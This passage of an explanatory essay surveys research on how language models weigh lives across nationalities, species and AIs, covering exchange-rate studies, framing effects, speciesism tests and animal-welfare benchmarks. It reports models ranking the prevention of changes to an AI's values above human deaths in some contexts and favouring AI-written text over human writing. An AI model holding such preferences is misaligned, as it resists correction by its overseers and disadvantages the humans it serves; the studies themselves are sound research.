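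The second formula can make a small preference look very large. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (the gap in b ÷ a). With a gap of 1.15, the rate is about 10 when a is 0.5 and about 100 when a is 0.25. So a very high exchange rate may mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that its answers hardly change with the number of people.

These questions identify people by country. The model does not favour Americans, even though they wrote much of its training text, so it is not favouring people who resemble the writers of that text. It may have learned to show more concern for people in poorer countries, but the experiment did not test the reason for this order.

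Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer for the opinion outlet Pirate Wires, ran the same kind of test on newer models and reported that most valued the lives of white people and men less than those of other groups. GPT-5 valued the other racial groups almost equally but valued white lives at about a twentieth of theirs. Grok 4 Fast was the only model that came close to treating everyone equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among the immigration groups and "illegal aliens" second lowest. The two phrases describe the same people, which suggests the model was responding to the tone of the label.

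*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of countries, animals, religions and policies for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so these newer models also answer consistently when the format stays the same. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers still newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but it measures which countries they trust and whose growing influence they would welcome. Someone could trust a government less without thinking its citizens' lives worth less, so the dashboard is not a replication of the exchange rates.

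### Changing the question

GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options or placed the questions inside software logs.

A reader who reran the code found a larger problem. The question never said that the people in the rejected option would die, so a model could treat it as a choice between two pieces of good news. The reader rewrote the options to say who would die in each case:

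| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording, rerun | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the gap disappeared. Mazeika replied that the wording in the terminal illness test already implied a choice between the groups, and that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. When other researchers let GPT-4o choose a neutral option, it consistently valued lives equally across nationalities. Forcing a choice can make a slight preference look like a firm ranking.

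Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar weaknesses in surveys of models' cultural values. They questioned whether the answers reflect a stable property of the model, whether a model that agrees with a culture on some issues will agree with it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture.

The largest test of how context affects models' choices is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026). It gave five models the same choices, either without context or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. The models could reason before choosing. The 50 outcomes they chose between included deaths averted in seven world regions, animals saved, sums of money and events affecting the AI itself.

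The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96; for instance, saving lives stayed above receiving money. But 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and for a typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rankings of animals and human lives were among the least stable. In a separate test of one model's country preferences, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%.

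People's answers also depend on framing, as the students' concern for animals did in the experiments by Bastian and colleagues. So instability doesn't prove that a model has no preferences, but it means we shouldn't treat "10 American lives for one Japanese life" as a fixed fact about GPT-4o. The evidence that the model values nationalities differently is better than the evidence for the size of the difference.

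### From answers to actions

A model that ranks lives unequally in a questionnaire might still treat people equally when it does a job. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' choices match their rankings by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still only answering hypothetical questions, so the test did not measure how they treat people when doing a job.

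*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then used its rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between the models' preferences and their actions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. These findings are a reason to test a hospital's triage system, for example, on realistic patient records that differ only in the patient's nationality.

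### Dogs, pigs and chimpanzees

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with people using tests that psychologists had already given to humans. One was a speciesism questionnaire that Caviola and colleagues had developed. In another, respondents chose which of two sinking boats to save, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs. The numbers ranged from one human and 100 animals to 100 humans and one animal. In a third, respondents chose whether a human or a chimpanzee should get a medicine, given descriptions of how mentally capable each was.

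| Test | Seven models | Adults | Children aged 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speciesism questionnaire (1 to 7, higher is more speciesist) | 1.8–3.3 | 3.6 | not tested |
| Boats, humans over dogs (0 is no bias, 15 is always humans) | 13.4–15.0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| Boats, humans over pigs (same scale) | 14.3–15.0 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Medicine, both highly capable (1 is human, 4 is no preference, 7 is chimpanzee) | 4.0 | 1.7 | not tested |
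| Medicine, less capable human and more capable chimpanzee (same scale) | 4.0–7.0 | 2.7 | not tested |

The models gave less speciesist answers than people did on the questionnaire, but in the boat dilemma they almost always chose to save one human rather than 100 dogs. When the question described mental capacity, they stopped favouring the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh capacity rather than species, and that they favour the human in the boat dilemma because they assume humans are more capable.

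The other possibility is that models respond to whatever the question emphasises. A question that describes two patients only by their mental capacities strongly suggests that capacity should decide. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test whether an irrelevant trait would have had the same effect. The models may also have been trained on these published tests and learned which answers sound ethical.

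If models do weigh capacity, people are in danger too. Asked to choose between two humans, six of the seven models clearly favoured the more capable one, with average scores between 1.0 and 2.4 on a scale from 1 (a definite choice) to 4 (no preference). Human respondents averaged 3.2. An AGI that made medical decisions this way would put babies and people with advanced dementia last.

Jotautaitė and colleagues found a different pattern when they had four models write freely, continuing sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. For pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along 59% of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they refused 95% of the time. They also used euphemisms in 54% of the texts about farmed animals, compared with 22% of the texts about the other animals.

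The distinction between food animals and other animals, which many people and laws draw, explains this pattern. Evolutionary distance can't explain it, since all of these animals except the chicken are equally related to us, and the animals' minds can't easily explain why the models treated pigs so differently from dogs. But the models' preference for dogs doesn't appear in every task. When the same research put one dog and one pig in the sinking boats, the models showed little preference, whereas people favoured the dog.

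The researchers also wrote, with an AI's help, 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, 17 models identified 86% of them as speciesist but labelled only 34% morally wrong. They labelled statements about fur wrong most often (49%) and those about meat least often (28%). Among the six most common animals in the statements, the rate was highest for rabbits (69%) and lowest for sheep (27%). Sheep ranked below fish, which are much more distantly related to us, so the order doesn't follow how closely each animal is related to humans.

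It fits human custom better, and partly fits the law. Many countries restrict fur farming, while few people question the use of sheep. The US Animal Welfare Act protects laboratory rabbits but not farmed sheep. But the statements about each animal described different uses, so the scores don't show how a model would judge a rabbit and a sheep in the same situation. The statements also reflected only Western attitudes and left out dogs and cats.

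### Advice that could harm animals

Other benchmarks test the advice models give. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes AnimalHarmBench, which Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues built in 2025 from 4,350 questions. They took 1,850 from Reddit and generated the rest by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 templates, such as asking what an animal is good for. Three AI models then judged the answers for the risk of harm.

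Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, since renamed ANIMA, replaced the first version with a test of how models reason about animals. It has 26 questions and 13 scoring criteria. One question asks for advice on a cricket protein bar to see whether a model mentions the insects' welfare unprompted. The scores depend on what the designers count as good reasoning, and a model could raise its score by adding a sentence about welfare without otherwise changing its advice.

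According to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, nearly any AI will agree that it cares about animals, but that may not affect its advice, and its answers to a repeated question vary more than a person's would. A test of behavior has the model act as a travel agent and checks whether it books an activity that harms animals, such as a bullfight. Models tended to do worse than choosing at random, which would avoid the harm 65% of the time. This is partly because the designers made the harmful activity the best match for the customer's request, so a model that simply followed the request would choose it.

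### How models treat other AIs

Some models' answers have also favoured AIs. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The first result may depend on the word "you", which the model may not have taken to mean an AI. In a smaller rerun, GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life far more for "you" than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and least for an unnamed AI assistant.

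Trhlik and colleagues found that context similarly affected how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked outcomes. When the task was a school essay, the model ranked preventing a change to the AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when the task was a video blog, and in no region in the other three settings.

A preference for AI-written text has more direct consequences, because companies already use models to sort and recommend things. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between products or scientific papers from descriptions written by humans or by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the AI-written versions. To check whether the AI text was simply better, the researchers compared the models' choices with those of human judges. They warned that AI agents with this bias could discriminate against humans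 in general. Picking a product is close to what a shopping agent would do, although no one bought anything in the experiment.

The bias is implicit, so the models must be responding to something in the writing, such as its style. Each model might favour its own kind, as the reader who criticised Byrnes expected AGIs to do. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models evaluating texts recognise and favour their own. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data from Laurito and colleagues and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. Instead, the models all seem to prefer AI prose. This would still hurt a job applicant who writes her own letter, but she could avoid this by having a chatbot write it, which wouldn't help if the model were responding to the fact that she is human.

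### Whose values to train in

Jotautaitė and colleagues argue that developers' work on fairness covers human categories such as race, gender and nationality but largely ignores animals, and that training optimises models for human preferences. They think this would be fairly easy to change, because the models already recognise speciesist statements and would only have to judge them differently. But developers would first have to decide which of the models' judgements are wrong, and people disagree far more about eating meat than about racism.

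Mazeika and colleagues propose letting a citizens' assembly decide what a model should prefer. They simulated one with a language model, using six imaginary citizens for each question. Each citizen had a political party, along with an age, job, income and other details from US census data. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the assembly's votes. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%, so developers can shift such answers easily. The experiment didn't show that the model would act on its new preferences.

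An assembly of Americans would represent foreigners and animals only as far as Americans cared about them. Byrnes's plan, in which an AGI protects animals when people want it to, has the same limit. Real assemblies could hear from experts on animal welfare, as Birch proposes for his citizens' panels, but the members and the people who chose the questions would still be human.
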